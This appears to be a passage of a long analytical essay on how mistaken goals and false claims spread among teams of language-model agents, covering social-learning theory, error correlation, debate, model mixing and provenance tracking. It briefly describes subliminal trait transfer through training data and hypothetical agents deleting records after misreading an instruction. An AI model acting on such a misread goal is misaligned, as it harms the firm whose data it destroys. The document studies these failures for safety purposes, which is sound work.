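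AI teams can also misjudge evidence in new ways. Deleted records may be more noticeable in a log than records an agent examined and kept. In an extension of the 2020 model, agents that slightly underestimate such a difference become certain of the most extreme state. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) studies agents that are slightly wrong about which of their predecessors' actions they get to see, and that treat a missing observation as a definite action. Arbitrarily small errors of this kind can also destroy learning. Similarly, B might see an untouched file and assume A decided to keep it, when A hadn't opened it yet.

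### When small errors do little harm

In *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, Bohren and Hauser (2021) reach the opposite conclusion about small errors. Their setting has two possible states, and the agents also act in turn and see all earlier actions. The agents almost surely learn the truth if their models of the signals and of each other are close enough to correct.

In one example, some agents read their private signals with a slant towards one state. When half the population does this, everyone still learns the truth even if the biased agents read a perfectly neutral signal as roughly 75% in favour of their preferred state. With stronger bias, learning fails, and agents who read their own signals correctly but do not know about the others' bias do just as badly as the biased ones.

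The two results are consistent because Bohren and Hauser assume that some agents act only on their own signals. These agents made up a tenth of the population in this example. Their actions keep depending on the truth, so there is always some evidence that the group's beliefs haven't influenced. *Strategic Observational Learning* (2022) gives the same explanation, that decoupling doesn't occur in Bohren and Hauser's model.

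Both results can occur in the database example. The firm wants 80. Suppose that some agents ignore their colleagues and read the instruction correctly on average, and that the other agents know how many of these independent agents there are. The table shows the belief the others settle on, calculated from the simplified model.

| Independent agents | Expectations wrong by up to 5 points | Wrong by up to 1 point |
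|---|---|---|
| Half | 75 | 79 |
| One in ten | 64 | 75 |
| One in a hundred | 52 | 60 |
| None | 50 | 50 |

If the share of independent agents stays fixed, beliefs approach the truth as the error shrinks. But if that share approaches zero while the error stays fixed, beliefs approach 50. Frick and colleagues (2021) make the same point about Bohren and Hauser's result: the less outside information a group receives, the smaller the error it can tolerate.

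Premise 4 is therefore a matter of degree. Whether the principal's evidence is too weak depends on how badly the agents misjudge each other. If a team gets direct signals only occasionally, its agents need to understand each other very accurately.

### Underrating one's peers

Some errors about partners even help. In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024) model agents that choose in turn between two options and misjudge the quality of one another's private signals. Very strong signals are possible but rare in the model. If agents mildly underrate their peers' signals, the expected number of wrong choices is finite, even in cases where it would be infinite for perfectly calibrated agents.

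An agent that underrates its predecessors gives its own signal too much weight. It makes more mistakes, but later agents benefit because they can infer more of what it knows from its action. This also makes it more likely that an agent will break a wrong consensus.

Whether agents are mildly or too condescending depends on how rare they think very strong signals are. Suppose about one signal in 100 is strong enough to leave an agent at least 99% sure of a given option, and signals become proportionally rarer as they get stronger. Ignoring constant factors, agents that thought such signals occurred once in 1,000 times would be mildly condescending. Agents that thought they occurred once in 10,000 times would be too condescending, and both options would keep recurring forever. Agents that overrate their peers can settle on the wrong option permanently.

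Arieli and colleagues cite an analysis of 13 experiments in which people gave others' choices less weight than would have paid best, so people may already have some of this protection. For a team of AI agents, the result supports telling each agent to trust its own reading of the instruction a little more than seems justified. It doesn't support ignoring the other agents or cover misjudged biases, which can ruin learning however small the misjudgement.

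### Teams with some correct members

In the 2020 model, a few well-informed agents can keep the others close to the truth under some conditions. Frick and colleagues add agents that know the true distribution of types and know that some of their partners are mistaken about it. If these agents also know exactly how many partners are mistaken, they learn the truth. Their behaviour then depends on the truth, so the mistaken agents come close to it too if their error is small enough. Even a tiny share of correct agents can have this effect, but the rarer they are, the smaller the error must be.

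The benefit disappears if the well-informed agents are slightly wrong about how many of their partners are mistaken, for example if they think the share is 20% when it is 21%. As long as the two groups hold different beliefs and behave differently, the mix of actions won't quite match what the well-informed agents expect, and they will revise their beliefs about the state to explain the difference. Except in cases at the ends of the range, the mismatch disappears only when both groups believe the same thing. Nobody's behaviour then depends on the truth, and everyone can end up certain of the same wrong state, just as if all of them had been mistaken from the start.

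A checker that only watches its teammates would therefore need to know exactly how many of them are mistaken, which no designer is likely to know. In Bohren and Hauser's model, where some agents always act on their own signals, an agent whose own model is approximately correct learns the truth no matter how wrong the others are. A designer without the exact count can still have some agents work from the firm's instruction without looking at anyone else's files.

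## Whether independent models protect the team

An agent that works only from the firm's instruction can't pick up mistakes from its colleagues, but it may misread the instruction exactly as they did. Premise 5 is that no member's own model independently rejects the error. Agents with different names, roles and developers can still make the same mistakes, so those differences don't show whether this premise is true.

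Here, two agents are independent if a mistake by one on a task doesn't change the chance that the other also gets it wrong. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) applies this idea to picking teams of three from 11 open models of similar size. Its method scores each pair of models on how often they fail on the same questions and how similarly they spread their probabilities over the possible answers. On seven benchmarks, teams picked this way got 75.5% of questions right, a small gain over the 74.7% for teams picked for accuracy alone. Random teams got 71.9%.

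The accompanying mathematical analysis uses a simplified model in which a team fails only when all three members prefer the same wrong answer. If A wants to delete the older copy of each record and B wants to delete the newer one, both are wrong, but they will soon notice a problem.

### Effective team size

Let r be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. Two checkers that each miss an error 20% of the time will both miss it with probability 0.04 + 0.16r. At r = 0.8, that is about 17%, so the second checker adds little compared with the 20% miss rate of one checker alone.

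For a team of N agents in which every pair has the same correlation, the effective team size is

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics. It gives the number of independent agents whose average answer would be as noisy as the average of the N correlated ones. Ten agents at r = 0.8 count as about 1.2 agents, and at r = 0.1 they count as about 5.3. As the team grows, the effective size approaches 1/r, so a team at r = 0.8 never counts as more than 1.25 agents.

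A team's confidence in its consensus should also depend on its effective size. Suppose ten agents start at even odds, and each one's reading of the instruction favours deletion by 2 to 1. If they treat the readings as independent, they reach odds of 1,024 to 1. If the noise in the readings is normally distributed, the correct log-odds are the average reading's log-odds multiplied by the effective team size. The odds should then be only 2.3 to 1 (a probability of 70%) at r = 0.8, and 38 to 1 at r = 0.1.

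### Correlation before and after the agents talk

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured the effective size of teams of up to 30 language-model agents. The agents answered hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), arithmetic word problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The main experiments used copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

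Each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it saw the other agents' answers and reasoning before each revision. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In the noise condition, it saw what other agents had written about unrelated questions.

The table gives the effective size of a 30-agent team after the last round, calculated from how varied the agents' answers were. The percentages are the share of questions on which all 30 agents agreed on a wrong answer.

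| Task | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 (30%) | 1.21 (24%) | 1.37 (14%) |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 (26%) | 6.10 (3%) | 6.44 (2%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.15 (48%) | 1.29 (35%) | 1.76 (11%) |

The figures above 6 for GSM-Hard overstate how diverse the agents are. Agents that all get an arithmetic problem wrong can still look diverse, because their wrong answers can be different numbers. If we count only whether each agent was right or wrong, the correlation on GSM-Hard was 0.91 after debate and 0.69 after self-correction. By the formula, 30 agents then count as about 1.1 independent agents after debate and 1.4 after self-correction.

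Some of this correlation exists before the agents exchange anything. On MMLU-Hard, agreement between agents was 0.97 in the first round, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, and 0.94 after debate. On GSM-Hard, agreement started at 0.51 and rose to 0.78 after debate, but was 0.42 after self-correction, so the exchange produced much of the final agreement on this task.

Copies' errors are correlated from the start because the same questions are hard for every copy of a model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, sampled independent answers from 13 open models and found an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of copies, which makes five copies equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents. As more copies vote, the result converges on the answer the model gives most often. Going from 2 voters to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3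 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Raising one model's temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, made the errors less correlated but didn't make the vote more accurate, because the extra variety was spread over wrong answers.

For the correlation that comes from talking, Bertalanič and Fortuna derive an approximate rule:

r after = 1 − (1 − r before) × (1 − a)^(peers × rounds)

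Here r is agreement in answers, and a is the chance that a dissenting agent adopts the majority's answer for each majority member it sees in a round. The numbers of peers and rounds matter only through their product, so seeing two colleagues over six rounds should have the same effect as seeing four over three. This was roughly true for teams of ten on GSM-Hard, where agreement was about 0.5 when the product was 2, about 0.6 when it was 6, and between 0.66 and 0.69 when it was 12. On MMLU-Hard, agreement was high from the start and did not rise. If the rule holds more widely, limiting how many colleagues each agent can see will only slow convergence, unless the firm also limits the number of rounds.

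Conforming can also correct mistakes. In teams of ten on MMLU-Hard, a mistaken agent facing a correct majority adopted its answer 89% of the time, while a correct agent facing a mistaken majority gave in 60% of the time. On GSM-Hard the rates were 79% and 24%. Agents were therefore more likely to conform when the majority was right. But premise 5 is about the correct agent facing a mistaken majority, and on MMLU-Hard that agent usually gave in. Agents may find it easier to keep a correct answer in arithmetic because they can check the calculation. They can't check their reading of an ambiguous instruction that way, so the rate for goals could well be closer to 60% than to 24%.

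Debate and self-correction gave team accuracies within about two percentage points of each other on every task. But debate raised the share of GSM-Hard questions with a unanimous wrong answer from 3% to 26%. A principal who treats unanimity as a sign that the team has understood the job would be misled far more often.

### Mixing model families

Bertalanič and Fortuna also built teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. After debate, 30 mixed agents had a larger effective team size than 30 Qwen agents (1.34 versus 1.12 on MMLU-Hard, 2.25 versus 1.79 on GSM-Hard, and 1.27 versus 1.15 on GPQA Diamond). They conclude that, of the interventions they tested, only mixing architectures raises the ceiling on effective team size.

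However, their own results suggest that part of the apparent benefit of mixing may have come from replacing some of the unusually uniform Qwen agents. Teams made up entirely of Ministral agents reached 1.39, 2.45 and 1.56 on the three tasks, higher than the mixed teams on each. The comparison is rough because the mixed teams answered only 200 questions per task.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether mixing models improves accuracy. They combined five agents from each of two model families and compared each mixed team with the better of the two corresponding single-model teams. The table gives the difference in accuracy in percentage points.

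| Mixed team | Task | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | GSM-Hard | −25.1 | −26.0 |
| Qwen and Llama | MMLU-Hard | −12.4 | −15.0 |
| Llama and Ministral | GSM-Hard | +22.7 | +1.7 |
| Llama and Ministral | MMLU-Hard | −14.0 | −10.8 |

The mixed team did worse in six of eight comparisons. These were single runs with 100 questions per task, and the largest losses look suspicious. Before any exchange, at least one of the ten Qwen and Llama agents had the right answer on only 19.3% of the GSM-Hard questions, although a single Qwen agent in the main experiment got 25.6% right. Five of the ten agents were Qwen, so at least one agent should have been right about as often as a single Qwen agent, or more often. The runs therefore probably differed in more than which models were on the team.

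The two sets of results can both be true, partly because they measure different things. A team can make more varied errors and still be less accurate if half its votes go to a weaker model. This must explain some of the losses, because mixed teams also did worse under self-correction, where the agents never saw each other's answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same when models only voted. Five small models from different developers, with an error correlation of 0.54, were 7.8 percentage points more accurate when voting than their average member but 2.5 points less accurate than their best. A more varied team, with a correlation of 0.37, was also less accurate than its best member.

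Conformity then removes some of the remaining variety. On MMLU-Hard, at least one agent in the Qwen and Llama team initially had the right answer on 74.7% of questions. That share fell to 65.0% after debate but rose to 81.3% under self-correction. For the Llama and Ministral team, it went from 73.5% to 65.5% after debate and to 85.0% under self-correction. This share matters more for premise 5 than the vote does, because one member that keeps the right goal can still alert the others or the firm. But single-model teams reached 88% or 89% under self-correction, so mixing these particular models did not produce more right answers than asking one of them repeatedly.

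A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly conversation can use up an initial advantage. Take ten copies that start at r = 0.8 and ten mixed agents that start at r = 0.3. Suppose every agent sees all nine colleagues in each of two rounds, and each exposure removes 5% of the remaining disagreement. The rule above then gives:

| Team | r before | Effective size before | r after | Effective size after |
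|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| Mixed | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.72 | 1.3 |

After two rounds of discussion, the mixed team has little more protection against a wrong goal than the copies had before they spoke. To benefit from using different models, the firm would have to collect each agent's interpretation of the instruction before the agents start talking.

Mixing models works better when their errors can cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič also asked models for rough numerical estimates, such as those in physics and geography puzzles. The average of the five small models was typically off by 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five. The models still shared many biases. On 19% of the questions with plausible reference answers, all ten models they analysed erred in the same direction. A team might benefit from averaging when it decides how many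 records to keep, but not when it chooses between merging and deleting, which have no useful average.

### Stronger models

Most of these results come from small open models, but the available evidence suggests that copies of stronger models agree even more. Thirty copies of the larger Qwen2.5-32B had an effective size of only 1.24 on GSM-Hard after debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, debating teams of ten copies of this model reached 96.5% agreement on the same benchmark, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, had an effective size of 1.04 on GSM-Hard.

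High agreement among strong models is partly a good sign, because agents that are usually right will usually agree. Premise 5 depends on how often they make the same errors. Beaumaster and Schrater found that a single Claude Opus 5.5 observer was wrong 11% of the time and that all three were wrong at once 9% of the time. These rates imply an average correlation between errors of about 0.75 or more, so the three copies counted as at most 1.2 independent observers.

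Debate can still help strong reasoners. When ten copies of Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, debated MMLU-Hard questions, their accuracy rose from 86% to 90%. But the share of questions on which at least one copy was right fell from 93% to 91%, so the debate also eliminated the correct answer on a few questions.

Teams that mix commercial models have had inconsistent results. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) compares teams built from four such models with the best single-model team at the same cost. Some mixed teams did better, but on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, some did clearly worse. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that a team of Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Claude Haiku, with a judge to choose among their answers, won 93% of comparisons. A mixed team of only strong models won 81%. The finding is exploratory, but a judge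 that picks one answer can benefit from variety that a vote or a long discussion would lose. Neither study measured whether the agents understood what their principal wanted.

### Reading a partner and checking it

Using different models can help a team's agents catch more errors, but they will probably misread each other more often. Agents with the same model can understand each other well by asking what they would have meant themselves, but they share blind spots. Experiments have found these shared blind spots, while the claim that such agents understand each other well is derived from the theory of shared models.

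Some indirect evidence suggests that differences between agents make coordination harder. *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) studies grids of units that must reach agreement by signalling to their neighbours. Agreement was harder when two groups used different signalling protocols, and the difficulty grew faster as the protocols diverged. Training on varied protocols reduced the problem. The units are far simpler than language models, so this is only an analogy.

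*Consilience* (2026) is closer to the mail-order firm's situation, because each agent in its experiments holds different private evidence. The best single-model group got 98.3% of tasks right, and the best mixed group got 96.6%. Moving the same four models to different positions, so that each received different evidence, could change the mixed group's results considerably. A firm that mixes models therefore also has to consider which model receives the crucial message.

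Whether a team of copies or a mixed team is safer depends on where the error comes from. The next two examples use invented figures.

**An error in the shared model.** Suppose A, B and C are copies of a model that tends to interpret "clean up" as "delete". All three read the instruction as favouring deletion by 8 to 1, or +3 in log-odds (base 2). Their readings have the same cause, so together they are still worth only +3, a probability of 89%. If the agents treat the readings as independent and add them up, they reach +9, or 99.8%. A reached the same false confidence in the original example by counting its colleagues' copied work, but here no agent has seen another's files. The firm's vague reminder, worth −5, would lower the correct total to −2 but the inflated one only to +4, which still favours deletion. This assumes that the copies don't misread the reminder too.

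Suppose B and C run on two other models that lack this habit, and that the three models' errors are independent. If B and C each read the instruction as −2, the pooled total is −1, and the team leans towards merging. If B and C were copies of a single other model, their shared reading would count only once, so the pooled total would be +1 and the team would still lean towards deletion.

Suppose the firm accidentally sends A an old draft of its instructions that tells it to delete records, while B and C get the correct version. Only A makes the mistake, even though all three agents have identical weights. B would have made the same mistake if it had received the draft.

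Here the similarity helps B find the cause. Suppose B starts with a 5% suspicion that A has a different instruction, and thinks an agent with that instruction would delete records 80% of the time. A copy of B with B's own instruction would delete them perhaps 2% of the time. When B sees A's deletions, its suspicion rises to 68%. If A ran on an unfamiliar model, B might think A would delete records 20% of the time even with the correct instruction. B's suspicion would then rise to only 17%, giving it less reason to ask what A had been told. Misjudging a partner's habits is also the kind of error that ruins learning in Frick and colleagues' model.

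Even the well-informed B has worked out only that the instructions probably differ. It still has to ask the firm which version is current.

| Source of the error | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of A's model | The others probably share it, so A's work looks right to them | The others may see that A's work looks wrong |
| A's instruction | The others can see that A was probably told something else | The others see a difference but may put it down to A's way of working |
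| A false statement in everyone's instruction | Nobody can detect it from the instruction alone | Nobody can detect it from the instruction alone |

Whether two models err independently depends partly on what causes the errors. Copies of one model can make independent errors if the errors come from separate instructions. A misleading message that every agent reads can make models from different companies fail together. Giving copies different roles may do little to correct a habit they share. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that different prompts change the style of a model's answers more than its underlying errors, though they have not tested this.

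### Traits that pass through training data

A common base model can also matter because of a separate effect called subliminal learning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through apparently unrelated training data. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student shared a base model.

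*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights. In the paper's experiments with small open models, traits passed best with add-ons of a certain size and did not pass when the researchers trained all the weights. Passing on a trait also required similar system prompts in training and testing. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals under the original system prompt, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

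Subliminal learning works differently from the loop in this argument. When B infers a goal from A's files, it uses the deletions as evidence about the goal, and its weights stay the same. In subliminal learning, the student model trains on numbers unrelated to cats and acquires the trait because training changes its weights. The trait is also closer to a preference than to a belief about what a principal wants.

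Both channels could operate at once if the firm later fine-tuned B on A's work logs. If A actually preferred small databases, B might acquire some of that preference, even from logs that never mentioned deletion. Telling B what the firm wants would correct a false belief about the job but might not remove the preference.

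## How false claims spread in teams of language-model agents

A team should be able to correct a false belief about a fact more easily than one about its goal, because agents can check many facts without asking their principal. If outside evidence is ever strong enough to stop the loop, contrary to premise 4, it should be strong enough when the false belief is about a fact.

### A false claim as an infection

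In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) follow a single false claim through a team much as epidemiologists follow a disease. Suppose agent A wrongly tells the other agents that the new database can't store order histories. By the paper's definition, agent B adopts this claim if B's output implies it or B's conclusion would fail without it. If B starts looking for a separate archive for old orders, B has adopted the claim, even without repeating it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it doesn't count as adopting it.

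The model has two rates. The adoption rate β is the chance, in each round, that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given colleague who reads its output. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it, for whatever reason. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product runs over the agents whose output agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it. The second term covers an agent that doesn't hold the claim and adopts it from at least one of the agents it reads. Coverage is the average of sᵢ over the team.

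While few agents hold the claim, the equation is almost linear, and the claim grows if

βρ > δ

where ρ is the spectral radius of the network. Formally, this is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. More intuitively, count the routes that a message can take through the team. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of routes grows with each extra step, in the long run. If five agents all read one another, every route can continue to four others, so the radius is 4. If four workers exchange messages only with a coordinator, the routes multiply by four every second step, which makes 2 per step. In a one-way chain the routes run out, and the radius is 0.

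A small case, with invented rates, shows what the radius does. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 0.2, and let A alone start with the false claim. In a chain, B reads A and C reads B. In a loop, A also reads C, so there is always exactly one way onward and the radius is 1. The loop meets the growth condition and the chain does not. The update equation gives these coverages:

| Layout | Start | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
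|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 33% | 52% | 48% | 33% | 13% |
| Loop | 33% | 53% | 56% | 59% | 60% |

The layouts behave identically for the first two rounds because A's claim hasn't yet returned to A. In the chain, A eventually drops the claim and no agent passes it back, so B and then C drop it too. In the loop, C can persuade A again, and coverage settles at 1 − δ/β, or 60%. Over the first few rounds, the claim spreads almost as far without feedback as with it. Feedback mainly makes the claim persist, which resembles entrenchment. The model can't show amplification because it records only whether an agent holds a claim, not how confidently.

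### Wide coverage without feedback

Xie and colleagues estimated the two rates from teams of five language-model agents that exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 runs per layout. The table adds the spectral radii, which can be calculated from the layouts alone.

| Layout | Who reads whom | Spectral radius | Adoption rate | Recovery rate | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | A coordinator and four workers read each other | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
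| Layered | Each agent reads the one before it | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| Layered, with some links back | Some agents also read the one after them | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Decentralised | Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.98 |

The layered team is a one-way chain, so its spectral radius is zero. Its adoption rate times its spectral radius is therefore below its recovery rate of 0.5%, and the condition for early growth is not met. Coverage still reached 92%, because the condition describes long-run behavior and a message needs only four steps to travel the length of the chain. At such a low recovery rate, hardly any agent drops the message before the last one has read it.

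A false claim can reach nearly everyone in a team even if no agent hears its own claim again. Wide coverage alone is therefore not evidence that the agents amplified one another's mistake. In these runs, coverage was ten points lower when the chain had backward links, though with 20 runs the difference may be chance.

The adoption rate also doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of the agents. In the decentralised team, an agent whose four colleagues all carry the message adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%, compared with 92% for an agent with a single source in the chain. Four colleagues were apparently no more persuasive than one, although the model treats each as a separate chance to persuade.

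The larger problem is that these agents were passing on a random codeword. An agent counted as having adopted it if its output contained the exact string, so the fitted rates describe copying. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs with meaningful false instructions, its typical error rose from between 3 and 7 percentage points to about 17.

Meaningful claims do spread, though. In a separate test, agents in six popular frameworks for building such teams encountered a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth, an average of 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but reviewers did not reliably stop the claim.

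Xie and colleagues also report "consensus inertia", meaning that a false consensus gets harder to reverse the longer it lasts. They measured this by the amount of erroneous work the team produced before someone intervened, which rose from 1.0 rounds' worth when the correction came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6. Almost by definition, more bad work accumulates before a later correction, so the measure doesn't show whether the agents had become harder to persuade.

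### Predicting which errors grow

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, try to predict whether a team will amplify, weaken or correct an error. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an error in the input. A judge model scored how far each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. From a set of practice questions, the researchers estimated how strongly a change in one agent's output alters the next agent's input, and how strongly that alters the next agent's output. They then chained these effects along the workflow to predict the effect on the final answer.

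The method treats an agent that speaks in three rounds as three separate agents, which turns every feedback loop into a longer one-way chain. This works for any finite conversation. A loop still differs from an ordinary chain because the same agent appears at several points and may not recognise its own claim when the claim comes back.

Yu and colleagues tested a prediction method on six kinds of team, using three Qwen models. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the model, and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. The best simpler method, which related the initial error directly to the final output, reached 0.36 to 0.58. The main method is better at ranking situations than at estimating the size of effects. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 or 0.26 for the simpler method. The scores also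 depend on the judge model. Its judgments of factual errors agreed well with those of two stronger models, but that check used a different scoring procedure from the predictions.

An error that reached every agent at once lowered the teams' accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while an error that reached only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. The teams mostly limited the harm from one member's mistake, but did badly when all members had the same false evidence.

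### Coordinators

A coordinator can spread an error or stop it, depending on where the error starts. In two of the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, LangGraph and CrewAI, a coordinator directs several workers. Coverage of the false claim reached 100% in both when it began with the coordinator, but was 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI when it began with a worker.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports more striking figures from 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Its "error amplification" factor is an estimate, based on token counts in the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factor is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for a team with a coordinator, 7.8 for a team of equals that debate, and 17.2 for a team of independent agents. Independent agents never read one another's work, so the highest figure can't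 be due to claims passing between them. The factor did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

Failed tasks give a plainer comparison. The published success rates imply that independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, coordinated teams 1.01 times as often, and teams of equals 0.98 times as often. The independent teams did worst partly because the last step joined their outputs without comparing them. Kim and colleagues credit the coordinator with catching errors before they reach the final answer. This is consistent with the LangGraph and CrewAI results if coordinators filter what workers send them but no agent filters what the coordinators send.

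### Whether debate moves a team towards the truth

In many of these experiments the researchers supplied the error. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, also tested teams without supplying one. Six agents, drawn from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Without supplied errors, they made 0.94 times as many false claims in the last round as in the first. With supplied errors, they made 1.12 to 1.45 times as many, depending on the kind of interference. False claims grew least when the agents formed a ring and most when a few agents had many connections. However, the ring's "reproduction number", which should exceed 1 when false claims multiply, was 0.86 even though false claims grew by 18%.

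A slight decline is close to what Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) would predict. In *Debate or Vote*, they argue that debate, on average, moves agents neither towards the truth nor away from it. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent picks an answer with probability proportional to its count, reads other agents' answers and, for each answer it reads, adds 1 to that answer's count. If an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, for example because identical agents all read each other, its expected belief after the round equals its belief before it. A process with this property is called a martingale.

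The theorem concerns the average over many debates, and single teams can still go badly wrong. Suppose five identical agents each start with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, a 60% belief in the right answer. Each reads all five answers, including its own. The model then gives the following results after one round:

| Right answers among the five | Share of teams | New belief in the right answer |
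|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 80% |
| 4 | 26% | 70% |
| 3 | 35% | 60% |
| 2 | 23% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 40% |
| 0 | 1% | 30% |

The average across teams is still 60%, but most teams have moved away from it and have no tendency to return. A team that has dropped to 40% has an expected belief of 40% in every later round.

Such a team also becomes harder to correct. An agent that starts with two counts for the right answer and three for the wrong one has a 40% belief in the right answer, and five independent reports of that answer would raise it to 70%. After four rounds of debate its belief may still be 40%, but it now has 25 counts, so the same five reports would raise it only to 50%. The 20 counts added during debate are opinions that the agent treated as observations (premise 3). So although the martingale property rules out a general drift towards error, an error can still become entrenched in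 a particular team.

Confidence doesn't keep growing here as it did when agents shared posteriors, because these agents exchange single answers instead of beliefs. An agent that is 60% sure of one answer still gives a different one 40% of the time.

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a simple vote on seven tests, using teams of five copies of a small model. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72% for a single agent, 77% for a vote without debate, and 71% for a vote after five rounds of debate. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 68%. If agents slightly favor one answer, right or wrong, voting can make that answer almost certain to win, unless the effective team size is small.

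The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat during debate, as the theorem predicts. Arithmetic is a likely exception. The Qwen team scored 99% on it by voting without debate but 67% after three rounds of debate, below the 81% that a single agent averaged. Debate probably led these agents to abandon correct answers.

Real agents also don't always meet the model's assumptions. They can compare reasons, whereas the model's agents only count answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents gave in to a majority more often when it was right, which would move a team towards the right answer. When Choi and colleagues kept an agent's answer unchanged once it was right, accuracy after five rounds of debate rose from 71% to 83%. This requires knowing the answers in advance, but it suggests that much of the accuracy lost in debate is lost because agents abandon correct answers.

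### Belief or repetition

What an agent learns from other agents during a conversation exists only in its context, the text it reads. When it repeats a claim, it may have weighed the claim, or it may simply be continuing the text. The codeword is the clearest case of the latter, since it made no claim to believe and still reached between 82% and 100% of the agents.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, define a belief as a commitment, grounded in evidence, that a system stores, updates and acts on. They use this engineering definition to avoid the philosophical question about belief, and point out that a model's internal workings make it hard to tell whether it believes something, is only repeating it or has made it up.

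Several tests could help distinguish whether an agent is copying a claim, updating on it or becoming entrenched in it. Researchers could give the same team a plausible claim, an absurd one and a meaningless string. An agent that copies will pass on all three at similar rates, while an agent that weighs evidence should resist the absurd one. They could also set a task in which the claim matters but nobody mentions it, and see whether the agent acts on it. Another test is to ask agents for probabilities before and after each exchange, and vary whether the reports come from separate sources or are copies. Huang and colleagues did part of this and found that their models' responses shifted when other agents merely relayed a claim, so the models updated something, but not as a careful reasoner would. To detect entrenchment, researchers could compare how much contrary evidence it takes to change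 an agent's mind before and after the conversation.

Jamshidi's confidence scores come closest to a test of whether agent teams amplify factual errors. The agents' confidence in false claims fell between the first and second rounds in two of the three settings with supplied errors and no defence, from 0.66 to 0.54 and from 0.42 to 0.31. It rose from 0.60 to 0.64 in the third, where the component meant to check claims tended to accept false ones. Two rounds are limited evidence, but the pattern fits premise 4 because confidence in false claims grew only where correction was unreliable.

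Whether an agent believes a false claim or only repeats it matters mainly for how to correct the error. If the agent is only repeating the claim, deleting it from the agent's context should stop the repetition. But if agent B has already built an archive because of what agent A said about the database, deleting A's message will not remove the archive or the plans that depend on it.

### Tracking where a claim came from

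Xie and colleagues' remedy is a program that intercepts messages between agents and records which claims derive from which. It splits each message into single claims and compares each one with those it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones and returns those that contradict them to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. The program has three settings for handling the remaining, uncertain claims. The table below shows the results for each setting, averaged over three frameworks. Its first row is a comparison in which agents simply review their own messages.

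| Treatment of uncertain claims | Final output free of the false claim | Also usable | Tokens per usable, error-free run | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review only | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Forward with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Check those from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Check all | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

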